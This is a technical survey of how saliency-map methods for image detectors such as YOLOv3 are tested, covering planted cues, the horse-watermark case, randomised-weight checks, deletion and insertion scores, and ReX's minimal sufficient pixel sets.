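Nobody knows for certain what YOLOv3 uses to detect a sink, so a tester cannot judge whether a saliency map of a sink is right or wrong. Researchers can instead test the saliency method with two kinds of experiment. They can train a detector on photographs with an artificial cue and check whether the maps highlight it. They can also replace the detector's trained weights with random numbers, after which the maps should lose their pattern because nothing the detector learned is left.

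### A dot on every fire hydrant

In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk and colleagues planted a cue of this kind in COCO. They put a blue dot on the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box and a yellow dot on the top-right corner of every stop sign's box, then trained YOLOv3 on the marked photographs for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). The blue dot predicted a fire hydrant perfectly and marked the exact position of one corner of its box.

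They then tested the detector on ordinary COCO photographs, without dots. AP was 10.96% lower for fire hydrants and 12.69% lower for stop signs, but did not fall for the other classes. These are relative drops, presumably compared with a detector trained without dots. If that detector had an AP of 0.70 on fire hydrants, the one trained with dots would have about 0.62. So YOLOv3 still learned most of what it needed to detect hydrants without the dot, even though the dot was a perfect cue in training.

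Moving the dot caused more obvious errors. When the dot was well away from the hydrant, the detector drew a box on the background and labelled it a fire hydrant. In another photograph, it labelled a real hydrant as a bottle. When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower, probably because the detector had learned to treat the dot as a corner. The same paper's supplement also lists missed detections among the effects. These are all single examples, with no count of how often each error occurred.

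The map for the false hydrant highlighted the dot, as it should. A photograph of a stop sign gives better evidence. After the researchers added a yellow dot, the detector still found the real stop sign, but it also labelled a blue sign underneath as a stop sign. The map for the false detection highlighted the dot, and the map for the real stop sign did not. A method that highlights anything conspicuous would have highlighted the dot in both maps.

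The cause of the bottle error is less clear. The paper's main text attributes the error to the top of the hydrant, which resembles a bottle top, while a caption says the maps correctly identify the dot as the cause of both errors. Erasing the dot and running the detector again would show whether the dot caused it.

In the class-average maps, the dots appeared as a hot spot in the top-left corner for fire hydrants and the top-right corner for stop signs. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that developers could predict this sort of misbehaviour by looking through the averages. That may be so, but the experiment made the dots easy to find. The dot was always in the same corner for each class, which suits averaging by position. The averages also came from photographs with dots, and without the dots there would have been nothing to highlight. The people looking at the maps also already knew about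 the dots, because they had added them.

### The horse watermark

A better-known case involves a cue that nobody planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes local patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. Their AP on horses was almost identical, at 80.45% and 81.60%.

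The neural network's heat was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly on the lower left corner of the photograph, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and these came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the tag's effect by removing it from one image and adding it to another. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labeled the picture "horse". The neural network's output hardly changed when the tag was removed from the horse photograph. This makes the network a useful control, because any general damage from the editing would probably have affected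 its output too.

Petsiuk and colleagues credit clustering (grouping similar maps) with discovering the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues, however, report that people had already found it by looking at individual maps, and that clustering then separated the tagged photographs automatically. The work goes back to *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which used maps to look for flaws and biases in the same dataset.

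The clustering method, called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), shrinks every map of a class to 20 × 20 values and links each map to the ones most similar to it. Let w<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 if they do not, and let W be the table of all these values. D is a table with the number of links of each map on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The program computes

L = D − W

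and its eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describes how well connected the whole set is. Every completely separate group of maps gives one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

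For the neural network's horse maps, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The Fisher vector classifier's maps had clear jumps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Its four groups were: horses with riders; hurdles and other show-jumping scenery; tags in upright photographs; and tags in wide photographs.

Clustering did find one artificial cue by itself, in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the program filled the space beside each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. People in the same study had found another artificial cue by reading maps, but they had looked through maps of all 20 classes without noticing this one.

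Not all neural networks ignore the watermark. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a different network, VGG16, trained on the same photographs, and a map of a horse image in which the watermark had high importance. Its method produces a range of plausible values for each pixel's importance, and the watermark stood out even near the bottom of that range.

### When the tester does not know the cue

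The padding suggests that people may overlook a cue they do not expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image classifiers trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added an artificial cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background.

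The researchers tested whether the classifiers relied on the cue. They took images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. A classifier counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched. In normal classifiers, tested for comparison, fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue was added.

Four gradient methods produced the maps. The plain gradient measures how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking maps.

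The table shows some of the results for dogs and the tag. The numbers measure how similar two maps look. A score of 1 means they are identical, above 0.75 is high, and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies on the tag, tagged photographs, against the ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
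| Normal classifier, tagged photographs, against the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| The two classifiers against each other, photographs without a tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

When the tag was in the photograph and the classifier relied on it, the maps were close to ideal. But they were almost as close when the classifier ignored the tag, and the plain gradient's maps were closer in that case. A tester who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the classifier relied on it. The methods did better on the hand X-rays, where the plain gradient scored 0.65 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal one.

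The last row represents a tester who does not know about the tag and happens to look at photographs without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this tester to the problem. Their numbers are a little ambiguous, since a similarity of 0.4 means the two classifiers' maps did look different. In practice, though, the tester would have no normal classifier to compare with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the photograph. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and the methods performed poorly on it even when the tester knew what to look for.

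Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on an artificial cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been told about possible cues. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only for participants who knew about the cues and saw results from a different method, which measures how much the classifier depends on a concept the tester names in advance.

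*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this design and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. The sink maps are an example in its favour, since Petsiuk and colleagues had not expected the faucet. However, a faucet is a distinct object in a predictable place, unlike cues such as lighting or blur.

Adebayo and colleagues tested neither detectors nor masking methods, so it is also unclear how far the false alarms carry over to D-RISE. Covering a tag that the detector does not use should leave its output unchanged, so a masking method ought to give fewer false alarms than a gradient. The map for the real stop sign fits this expectation because it stayed cool on the dot, but it comes from a single photograph.

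### Randomised weights

Some maps look convincing whatever the network has learned. An edge filter, which needs no training, turns a photograph of a dog into a line drawing that a person could easily mistake for an explanation. We can test for this by randomising the network's weights and computing the map again. If the map still outlines the dog, the outline comes from the photograph and not from anything the network learned.

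Petsiuk and colleagues ran the randomised-weights check on D-RISE and report that the maps became unintelligible. This is expected, because D-RISE computes its map from the detector's outputs alone, so meaningless outputs give a meaningless map. The check is more informative for gradient methods, because their signal passes back through every layer, and the arrangement of the layers can leave a pattern in the map even when the weights are random.

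In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the check to three detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 (an older one-stage detector) and EfficientDet-D0 (a newer one). They used guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, for twelve combinations of detector and method. They randomised more and more of the weights, starting from the last layers, and compared the resulting maps with the originals on 15 randomly chosen images.

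They scored the maps of the fully randomised detector by eye on six criteria. A map lost a point if it still traced edges, highlighted only the object in question, or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard. It gained a point if it spread over several objects, or if its texture or range of values changed. The highest score was 7, which all four methods reached on EfficientDet-D0. All four scored 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 with or without SmoothGrad, but guided backpropagation scored only 1.

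From this, Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the ability to explain a detection depends more on the detector than on the method. The scores support this for EfficientDet-D0 and SSD512, where the method made no difference. But on Faster R-CNN, changing the method shifted the score by four points, more than the gap between the other two detectors. Part of the difference between detectors may also come from how the method works on each one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on this detector the method becomes something like the plain gradient.

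The scores on Faster R-CNN were low because its guided backpropagation maps contained a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random. In a map of a pedestrian, a tester could mistake this pattern for a fine texture in the clothes. The checkerboard does not affect the D-RISE maps of the same detector, since D-RISE doesn't use gradients.

Whether the methods passed depends on how strict the standard is, and the paper doesn't apply one consistently. The results section says that all the methods passed, because every map changed in some respect, but the conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 gave maps that passed. Since the test used 15 images and a score assigned by eye, the safest reading is that guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN is unreliable and that the other combinations need a larger test.

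Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained SSD twice on sonar images of underwater rubbish, once with the true labels and once with random class labels and disturbed boxes. None of the saliency methods failed this check outright. The two detectors' maps differed substantially for a chain, but for some other objects they differed only in strength and texture. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore recommend running such checks for each class. A method that works on chains may be uninformative for the class the tester cares about.

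### Pointing, deleting and inserting

Randomisation can show that a map does not depend on the detector, but it cannot show that a map is correct. To compare methods, researchers use scores that a program can compute for thousands of detections, and Petsiuk and colleagues used three such scores.

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued point falls on the object, and the score is the share of maps that hit. The object's area can be defined by either its box or its exact outline.

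Deletion removes pixels from the photograph, beginning with the hottest, and records how well the detector's best remaining box still matches the original detection. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. Suppose the match starts at 0.9, drops to 0.1 once the hottest 10% of the pixels are gone, and reaches zero at 20%. With straight lines between these points, the area is

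0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.055

If the match had dropped to 0.1 only at 40% and to zero at 50%, the area would have been 0.205. The map would have given high importance to many pixels that the detection did not depend on.

Insertion instead starts with an empty image and adds the hottest pixels first, so a good map makes the match rise early and gives a large area under the curve.

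These are the scores for all of YOLOv3's detections in the 2017 COCO validation set:

| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| Plain gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |

D-RISE came first in every column, but its lead over the plain gradient in deletion was tiny. It also had an advantage in the last two columns, because deletion and insertion measured the match with the same formula that D-RISE uses to weight its masks. That formula includes the position of the box, while the two gradient methods explained only the class probability.

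A more basic problem, which Petsiuk and colleagues point out, is that the pointing game assumes the detector uses only the object. This is false for the detector trained with dots. A dot centred on the corner of the box lies three quarters outside it and usually misses the hydrant. If the detector drew a false box because of the dot, or found a hydrant mainly because of it, a correct map would be hottest on the dot and would probably count as a miss, while a wrong map that highlighted the hydrant would count as a hit. The same applies to a sink detected by its faucet. A tester who chose a mapping method by its pointing score would therefore favour methods that hide the reliance on context the tester wants to find.

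The D-RISE figures give some information about context if the maps are right. The hottest point on the map was outside the box in only about 3% of YOLOv3's detections. In another 12% it was inside the box but off the object, which may be background or just the imprecision of coarse masks. Context was therefore seldom the most important part of the photograph, although it may often have been the second most important. A breakdown by class would be more useful.

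Deletion and insertion avoid the assumption about context because they measure how the hot pixels affect the detector, wherever those pixels are. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) used versions of both scores in *DExT*, a toolkit for explaining detectors, to rank the same four gradient methods on the same three detectors. They made separate maps for the class and for each side of the box.

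| Detector | Guided backpropagation | The same with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | The same with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | Score 7, rank 3 | Score 7, rank 2 | Score 7, rank 4 | Score 7, rank 1 |
| SSD512 | Score 5, rank 3 | Score 5, rank 1 | Score 5, rank 4 | Score 5, rank 2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Score 1, rank 1 | Score 1, rank 2 | Score 5, rank 4 | Score 5, rank 3 |

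The score is from the randomisation check (higher is better), and the rank is from deletion and insertion (1 is best). On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation ranked first of the four by deletion and insertion but scored among the worst on randomisation. This is probably because detectors mostly do use the object. Any map that traces the dog will put the dog's pixels first, and deleting them makes the detection disappear. A map can therefore do well in deletion by reflecting the photograph instead of the detector. Such a map would fail in the cases of interest here, where the detector depends on something beside the dog.

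The two studies also differ on which detector is easiest to explain. The methods explained SSD512 most faithfully as measured by deletion and insertion, while EfficientDet-D0 did best in the randomisation check and had the visually cleanest maps. No method in the DExT study was clearly best for both the class and the box. Differences between classes also call for caution. In the study's sonar images, maps of a chain changed considerably between an untrained and a trained detector, but maps of a small hook changed much less.

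### Are masked images a fair test?

D-RISE, deletion and insertion all cover parts of a photograph, so one objection is that the covered photographs look like nothing in the training data. If the detector's confidence for a sink falls, the cause may be the hidden faucet or the unfamiliar grey patches.

Testing is more complicated for detectors than for classifiers because, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note in the DExT study, removing pixels in one place can make boxes appear or disappear elsewhere. The tester therefore has to decide which box to follow, and the study used two methods. The first followed the same network output throughout, even if it no longer resembled a detection. The second searched the final detections for a box of the same class with an IoU above 0.9, and recorded a class probability of zero if there was none. The second method is closer to what a user of the detector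 would see, but its threshold is strict. Moving a pedestrian's 40-pixel-wide box just 3 pixels sideways gives an IoU of 37 / 43, or 0.86, so the pedestrian would count as gone.

One reply to the objection is that D-RISE compares masked photographs with each other, not with a clean one. Each mask hides about half of the image, and the map depends on the difference between masks that hide the faucet and masks that leave it visible. Both kinds are equally strange overall, so the general effect of masking should largely cancel out, though effects that depend on location do not. If mask borders often create a false edge near the basin, that area will look important even if the detector doesn't use what is there.

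The planted dot addresses the objection more directly, because D-RISE used masked images there too and still found the right cause. This is good evidence that masking can reveal a small, bright cue that the detector relies on heavily. It is much weaker evidence that masking can reveal a cue that is spread out or only one of several, such as the scenery around a kite.

Testers can also vary what replaces the hidden pixels. Grey blocks add hard edges, which D-RISE reduces by softening the borders of its masks. Blurring looks more natural but leaves the colours and rough shapes, so the detector may still recognize a blurred faucet. Artificial background, such as painted tiles, can look entirely natural but may contain something that confuses the detector. Any filling can therefore affect the result, but if the detector misses the sink with all three, the missing faucet is a much better explanation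 than any one filling.

A more thorough remedy is to retrain the detector on masked photographs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But retraining produces a different detector, which may have learned not to rely on the faucet because the faucet was so often hidden. The result would then be weak evidence about the detector that a company intends to use.

How serious the objection is depends on what the map is used for. A method that is sometimes wrong is acceptable for choosing which regions to investigate, because the next test will reveal the error. But masked images are not enough to support the claim that a detector will miss sinks without faucets.

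### What people prefer

Petsiuk and colleagues also asked people to judge D-RISE maps for YOLOv3, which has an mAP of 55.3% on COCO, and YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller version with 33.1%. They selected 242 objects that both detectors had found, so that people could not tell from the detections which detector was better. For each object, five people saw the two maps side by side, labelled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2" in random order, and said which explanation was more reasonable. The 32 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

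Participants preferred the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of answers and the weaker detector's in 27.4%, and had no preference in the rest. When they had a preference, they chose the stronger detector's map about 65% of the time. This suggests that its maps contain something people associate with good detection, even when both detectors are right.

The participants did not know what either detector had used, so they could judge only whether a map agreed with their own idea of how to recognize the object. Their judgments therefore do not suggest that the maps are correct. Most people would expect a sink detector to rely on the basin, so they would prefer a map that highlights the basin to one that highlights the faucet, although the second may be the accurate one. In the dot experiment, the most useful map was one that most people would call unreasonable.

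The study also does not distinguish between participants who dislike a map because the detector relies on the wrong thing and those who dislike it because the map is noisy. Because the researchers chose only objects that both detectors had found, the answers do not show whether maps help people predict a missed detection.

The DExT study had 52 participants compare gradient maps in pairs and ranked the methods using the Elo system from chess. Participants preferred guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad for EfficientDet-D0 and SSD512, and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad for Faster R-CNN. Padmanabhan and colleagues consider this consistent with their deletion and insertion results, and the same method did come first overall in both. For the individual detectors, however, the participants' favourite came first in the deletion and insertion results only for SSD512, and for Faster R-CNN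 it came third out of four. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that such preferences are subjective and need not match what the detector used.

Even experts can read too much into a saliency map. In one DExT example, EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat. The highlighted area looked like a tail, so the caption says the detector was "imagining a long tail" for the dog. But the maps also highlighted striped background along the edges of the dog's body, which might equally have caused the mistake. Covering the supposed tail would test the first explanation, and replacing the stripes with a plain floor would test the second.

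## The smallest set of pixels that still yields a detection

A saliency map ranks the parts of a photograph by importance, but it does not show how many of them the detector needs. A tester can find out by masking the whole photograph, then uncovering pixels in order of importance until the detection returns. The aim is to find a minimal sufficient pixel set, which is a smallest set that still yields the detection when all other pixels are masked. Researchers at King's College London search for such sets with a tool called ReX. In 2025 they used it to measure how often a set includes pixels outside the object's bounding box.

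### How ReX finds a set

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly et al., 2024) defines the set by two conditions. First, the classifier must still output the same class as for the whole image when every pixel outside the set is replaced with a fixed masking value, such as black. Second, no smaller set within it may meet the first condition. The set is therefore "minimal" in the sense that no pixels can be removed from it, but a different set elsewhere in the image may be smaller.

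Trying every combination of pixels is impossible in practice, since even a 10 × 10 pixel image has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations. Chockler and colleagues also prove that an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist, so ReX approximates the smallest set.

It begins by ranking the pixels by causal responsibility. ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest masked. Four rectangles have 15 combinations, and 14 of these need a run, because the last is the whole image. The responsibility of a rectangle is

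r = 1 / (number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that contains it)

A combination counts only if all of its rectangles are needed for the detection. Suppose a photograph of a dog has rectangles A, B, C and D. No single rectangle yields "dog". A and B together do, and so do A, C and D, but no other pair does. A and B then have a responsibility of 1/2 each, and C and D have 1/3 each. A rectangle that belongs to no such combination has a responsibility of zero.

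ReX cuts the most responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels. While it examines the pieces of A, it leaves B visible, because A alone cannot yield "dog". The first cut can divide the dog's head evenly among all four rectangles, so that they have equal responsibility and ReX cannot usefully rank them. ReX therefore starts from 20 different random cuts and averages the results.

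The tool then masks the whole image and restores the pixels, most responsible first, until the original answer returns. It does not check afterwards whether some of the pixels it added early on are unnecessary, so the final set is sufficient but only approximately minimal.

These sets are often tiny, but their size depends heavily on the model. They covered 3% to 4% of the image on average with ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, and 14% to 22% with ViT, a transformer. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), one of several later papers to use ReX, notes that the model's confidence in a sufficient set is sometimes very low. For a detector, the size of the set would therefore also depend on the confidence threshold. A set that yields "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.26 is enough at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5.

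### Sufficient pixels and necessary pixels

Chockler and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a bus with a person blocking the view of its middle. The rear tyre alone was enough for ResNet50 to classify the image as a bus. The front tyre was also enough after ReX added a small piece of the rear one. In a photograph of a starfish, they found four separate sets of pixels, each sufficient for the classification. If a tester masked one of the four, the other three would still be visible, and the classifier would probably still recognize the starfish.

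A set of pixels is necessary if masking only those pixels in the photograph changes the detector's output. If a detector finds a bus whenever a wheel or the windscreen is visible, each part is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the detector misses the bus only when both are hidden.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that, for monotonic classifiers, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. A monotonic classifier never loses a correct answer when more of the image becomes visible. Suppose the windscreen alone is enough for a monotonic detector to find the bus, but masking a region that does not touch the windscreen makes the detector miss it. The windscreen is still visible, and the other visible pixels cannot undo the detection, so the detector should have found the bus, which contradicts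 the miss. A change that makes a monotonic detector fail must therefore affect every sufficient set.

Real detectors are not monotonic, as shown by the misclassified COCO objects that they labelled correctly once some regions were hidden. When a detector is not monotonic, a sufficient set and a necessary set can have no pixels in common. A change to the image may then cause a miss by adding misleading evidence, even though the pixels that supported the detection are unchanged.

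Having several sufficient sets also makes the deletion score harder to interpret. The score measures how quickly the model's confidence falls as the pixels ranked highest by the map are removed, and a lower score is meant to indicate a better map. Chockler and colleagues compare the starfish with a photograph of a bison that had a single important region. The deletion score was 0.32 for the starfish and 0.1 for the bison. They argue that the starfish map was good and that its score was higher because deletion had to destroy four sets instead of one. A map that showed only one of the four sets could have scored better while giving the tester less information.

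ReX can also look for complete sets, which are both sufficient and necessary. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), these are generally larger than sufficient sets. They would be more useful for predicting missed detections, but the main study of detectors used only sufficient sets.

### How much of a set is outside the box

*You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), the King's College group's first adaptation of ReX to detectors, calls it a "non-controversial assumption" that a good explanation lies inside the bounding box, since the box contains all the information needed. The tool put back only pixels from inside the box, so it could not have revealed that a detector relied on context, such as a faucet outside the box when detecting a sink. The paper also counted saliency outside the box as an error in a competing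 method.

Even inside the box, some sets were unexpected. In one photograph showing a person's whole body, a foot was enough for the detector to report "person". Kelly and colleagues remark that people would more likely have chosen the face. Their faster search stopped at one sufficient set, and the face may have been another, so the result does not show that the detector needed feet.

Two years later, three members of the group dropped the restriction. In *Out-of-the-box*, which appeared in December 2025 and was later revised, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler ran ReX on COCO test photographs with YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a transformer detector. They used photographs in which the detector found exactly one object, and calculated how much of each set lay inside the detector's box:

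inside share = |S ∩ B| / |S|

S is the sufficient set, B is the box, S ∩ B is the set of pixels they share, and the bars mean the number of pixels in a set. If a sufficient set has 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the box, the inside share is 300 / 400 = 0.75.

The table combines the main results with figures from the appendix. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the more confident of two detections always has the larger inside share, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

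| Detector | Photographs | Sets not fully inside the box | Sets fully outside the box | Correlation of inside share with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 5,437 | 62.45% | 0.9% | 0.30 |
| RT-DETR | 2,717 | 63.29% | 6.7% | 0.27 |
| Faster R-CNN | 590 | 74.58% | 0.4% | 0.11 |

The figures for Faster R-CNN are the least certain, because the appendix's percentages for sets outside, partly inside and fully inside its boxes add up to about 106%.

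The 62.45% includes every set with even one pixel outside the box, so it can make the sets seem to lie further outside the box than they did. The appendix lists the average share of a set's pixels inside the box at each confidence level. These averages imply an overall mean of about 0.86 for YOLOv11, which leaves about one pixel in seven outside.

Some of those outside pixels may have little to do with context in the usual sense. Locating the edge of an object requires some information about what is next to it. The pieces that ReX uncovers can also straddle the edge of the box. The boxes here are the detector's own, so if a box cuts off a cat's tail, the tail's pixels count as outside although they belong to the cat. The inside share does not distinguish any of these pixels from distant background, such as a lamp on the other side of the room.

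Because ReX's sets are only approximately minimal, a set may still be sufficient without some of its outside pixels. If a patch of carpet ranked slightly above the last important piece of the cat, ReX would have added the carpet first and left it in. One could check this by masking the outside pixels in each set and running the detector on the rest. If it still detects the cat, the carpet was not needed.

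The sets fully outside the box are harder to explain. For RT-DETR, they make up 6.7%, or about 180 photographs, and in most of these the original detection had a confidence of at least 0.85. A transformer could rely strongly on distant context. However, the definition of a sufficient set requires the same classification but does not specify how closely the new box must match the old one. If ReX accepted a box anywhere in the image, the uncovered pixels might show a second object of the same class that RT-DETR had scored too low to report. Someone would need to look at the 180 photographs to tell these cases apart.

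The inside share correlates only weakly with confidence across individual detections, but its average differs a lot between low and high confidence. For YOLOv11, the mean inside share was 0.53 for detections with a confidence of 0.20 to 0.29 and 0.94 for those above 0.91. Part of this difference could come from poorly placed boxes, which may be more common among low-confidence detections. If the rest reflects real reliance on context, that reliance is concentrated in the detections closest to falling below the confidence threshold.

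Navaratnarajah and colleagues also calculated the Dice coefficient, another measure of overlap:

Dice = 2 |S ∩ B| / (|S| + |B|)

The Dice score between the pixel set and the box fell slightly as confidence rose, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.18. They take this as a sign that even confident detections depend on pixels outside the box. This is doubtful because Dice also falls when a set inside the box gets smaller. With a box of 4,000 pixels, a set of 400 pixels entirely inside it scores 800 / 4,400, or 0.18, while a set of 200 scores 400 / 4,200, or 0.10. If confident detections need fewer pixels, Dice would fall even if their use of context did not change.

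### What happens when the pixels change

Navaratnarajah and colleagues then tested whether changing the pixels in a set makes the detector fail. They blurred the pixels, added noise, shifted them slightly or altered their values by a fixed amount, testing the inside and outside pixels separately. Each test applied a single change, and they did not search for the most effective one. They report that changing the inside pixels removed 7.8% of YOLOv11's detections, compared with 3.3% for the outside pixels. For RT-DETR, they report 0.10% and 0.07%.

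These percentages need some care because the paper does not state the totals behind them, and the average areas it gives for RT-DETR match those in the appendix's table for Faster R-CNN. The appendix also gives the number of removed detections, and the following table adds up these counts over the four kinds of change.

| Detector | Removed by changing inside pixels | Removed by changing outside pixels |
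|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 2,946 | 1,252 |
| RT-DETR | 59 | 38 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39 | 25 |

If every photograph went through each kind of change once, the rates would be 13.5% and 5.8% for YOLOv11, 0.5% and 0.3% for RT-DETR, and 1.7% and 1.1% for Faster R-CNN. Many sets had no outside pixels to change, and leaving out those photographs would raise YOLOv11's rate for outside pixels to about 9%. On any of these readings, YOLOv11's detections survived most of the time, and those of RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN nearly always did.

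So pixels outside the box are often part of a sufficient set, but a simple change to them seldom makes the detector miss the object, most likely because a photograph usually contains several sufficient sets. If YOLOv11 can recognize a cat from its face and the edge of the sofa, or from its back and tail, then blurring the sofa leaves the second set intact. *Out-of-the-box* gives the same explanation and adds that no known tool for detectors finds more than one sufficient set per object.

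The changes were also mild, and a blurred sofa may support the detection nearly as well as a sharp one. Masking the outside pixels completely in the full photograph would better test whether they are necessary.

For YOLOv11, successful changes covered an average of 948 pixels outside the box and 3,001 pixels inside it. The set contained fewer pixels outside the box to begin with, so the smaller area does not show that those pixels have a stronger effect. Showing that they matter more than their neighbours would require blurring an equally large area beside the box that is not part of the set and comparing the number of misses.

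Two of the published examples show why the detector's initial confidence matters. YOLOv11 detected a cake at 0.273, and each of the four changes to pixels outside the box removed the detection. A tiny drop would have been enough, because the study's confidence tables begin at 0.25. A clock is a somewhat stronger case because its initial confidence was 0.49. Blur, noise and a shift outside the box each removed the detection, while the fixed change in pixel values only lowered its confidence.

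### Changes found by searching

A computer search can find much more effective changes than a single blur. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared searches that could alter any part of the photograph with searches restricted to the sufficient set. They made this comparison under two conditions, one limiting the overall strength of the change and the other allowing strong changes to at most 0.5% of the pixels. The table shows how often each search removed the detection.

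| Change | YOLOv11 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Faint, anywhere in the photograph | 27.7% | 8.1% |
| Faint, only in the sufficient set | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Strong, up to 0.5% of pixels, anywhere | 76.9% | 18.0% |
| Strong, up to 0.5% of pixels, only in the sufficient set | 64.1% | 17.1% |

Restricting the faint changes to the set reduced the altered area for YOLOv11 from 98.7% of the photograph to 7.2%, and the changes succeeded only slightly less often. This is good evidence that the sets contain pixels that matter, and a separate comparison supports it. When the searches used only the detector's labels and boxes and had to keep the change hard to notice, those guided by the set or its map removed 28% to 33% of YOLOv11's detections, while noise in a band around the box removed 10%.

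With strong changes, however, the search did better when it could also alter pixels outside the set, even though the number of pixels to alter was the same. If the sufficient pixels were also the necessary ones, concentrating on them should have helped. Altering other pixels was evidently useful too, either because they supported the detection in another way or because changing them added misleading evidence.

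These figures don't measure the danger from context alone, because the searches could alter pixels inside the box too. They also don't show that a detector using an ordinary camera is vulnerable, because an attacker would have to run the detector many times beforehand and then edit the digital image before it reached the detector. Dust, rain or a cushion on the sofa would not produce such a pattern. Printed patches placed away from the object are a more practical threat, and researchers have studied them separately.

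### Masking values, crowded scenes and classes

Whether a set is sufficient depends on what replaces the other pixels. *3D ReX* (2025), which applies the tool to brain scans, says that the right replacement is open to debate and varies with the data, the task and the model. If the masking value were blue, the image classifier that had learned to treat plain blue padding as evidence of an aeroplane might need hardly any of the aeroplane. If the fully masked image already yields the class, the minimal sufficient set is empty by definition.

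In one relevant test, Chockler and colleagues pasted black rectangles onto photographs where they did not change the classification. On average, 97% of ResNet50's sufficient set lay outside the rectangles. This is reassuring unless ReX also masked with black. If it did, uncovering a rectangle would have changed nothing, so ReX could hardly have failed the test.

A set of pixels that is sufficient against black may fail against a real background. A foot on a black field yields "person", but the same foot in a shop window full of shoes might not. Chockler and colleagues considered a stricter definition, in which the set must work whatever the rest of the image contains, but rejected it because it gives much less intuitive results for images. For a tester who wants to know whether the detector will find a pedestrian in a new street, repeating the search with several real backgrounds would be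 a reasonable compromise.

The restriction to photographs with one detection also matters, because a street usually contains many objects. In a smaller test on 200 photographs with several detections, the faint changes removed 4.4% of YOLOv11's detections when allowed anywhere in the photograph and 4.2% when confined to the set. The strong changes removed about 13% either way. These rates are roughly a fifth to a sixth of the main ones, although *Out-of-the-box* describes the results as similar. The study used only COCO, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues say that generalizing would require other kinds of images.

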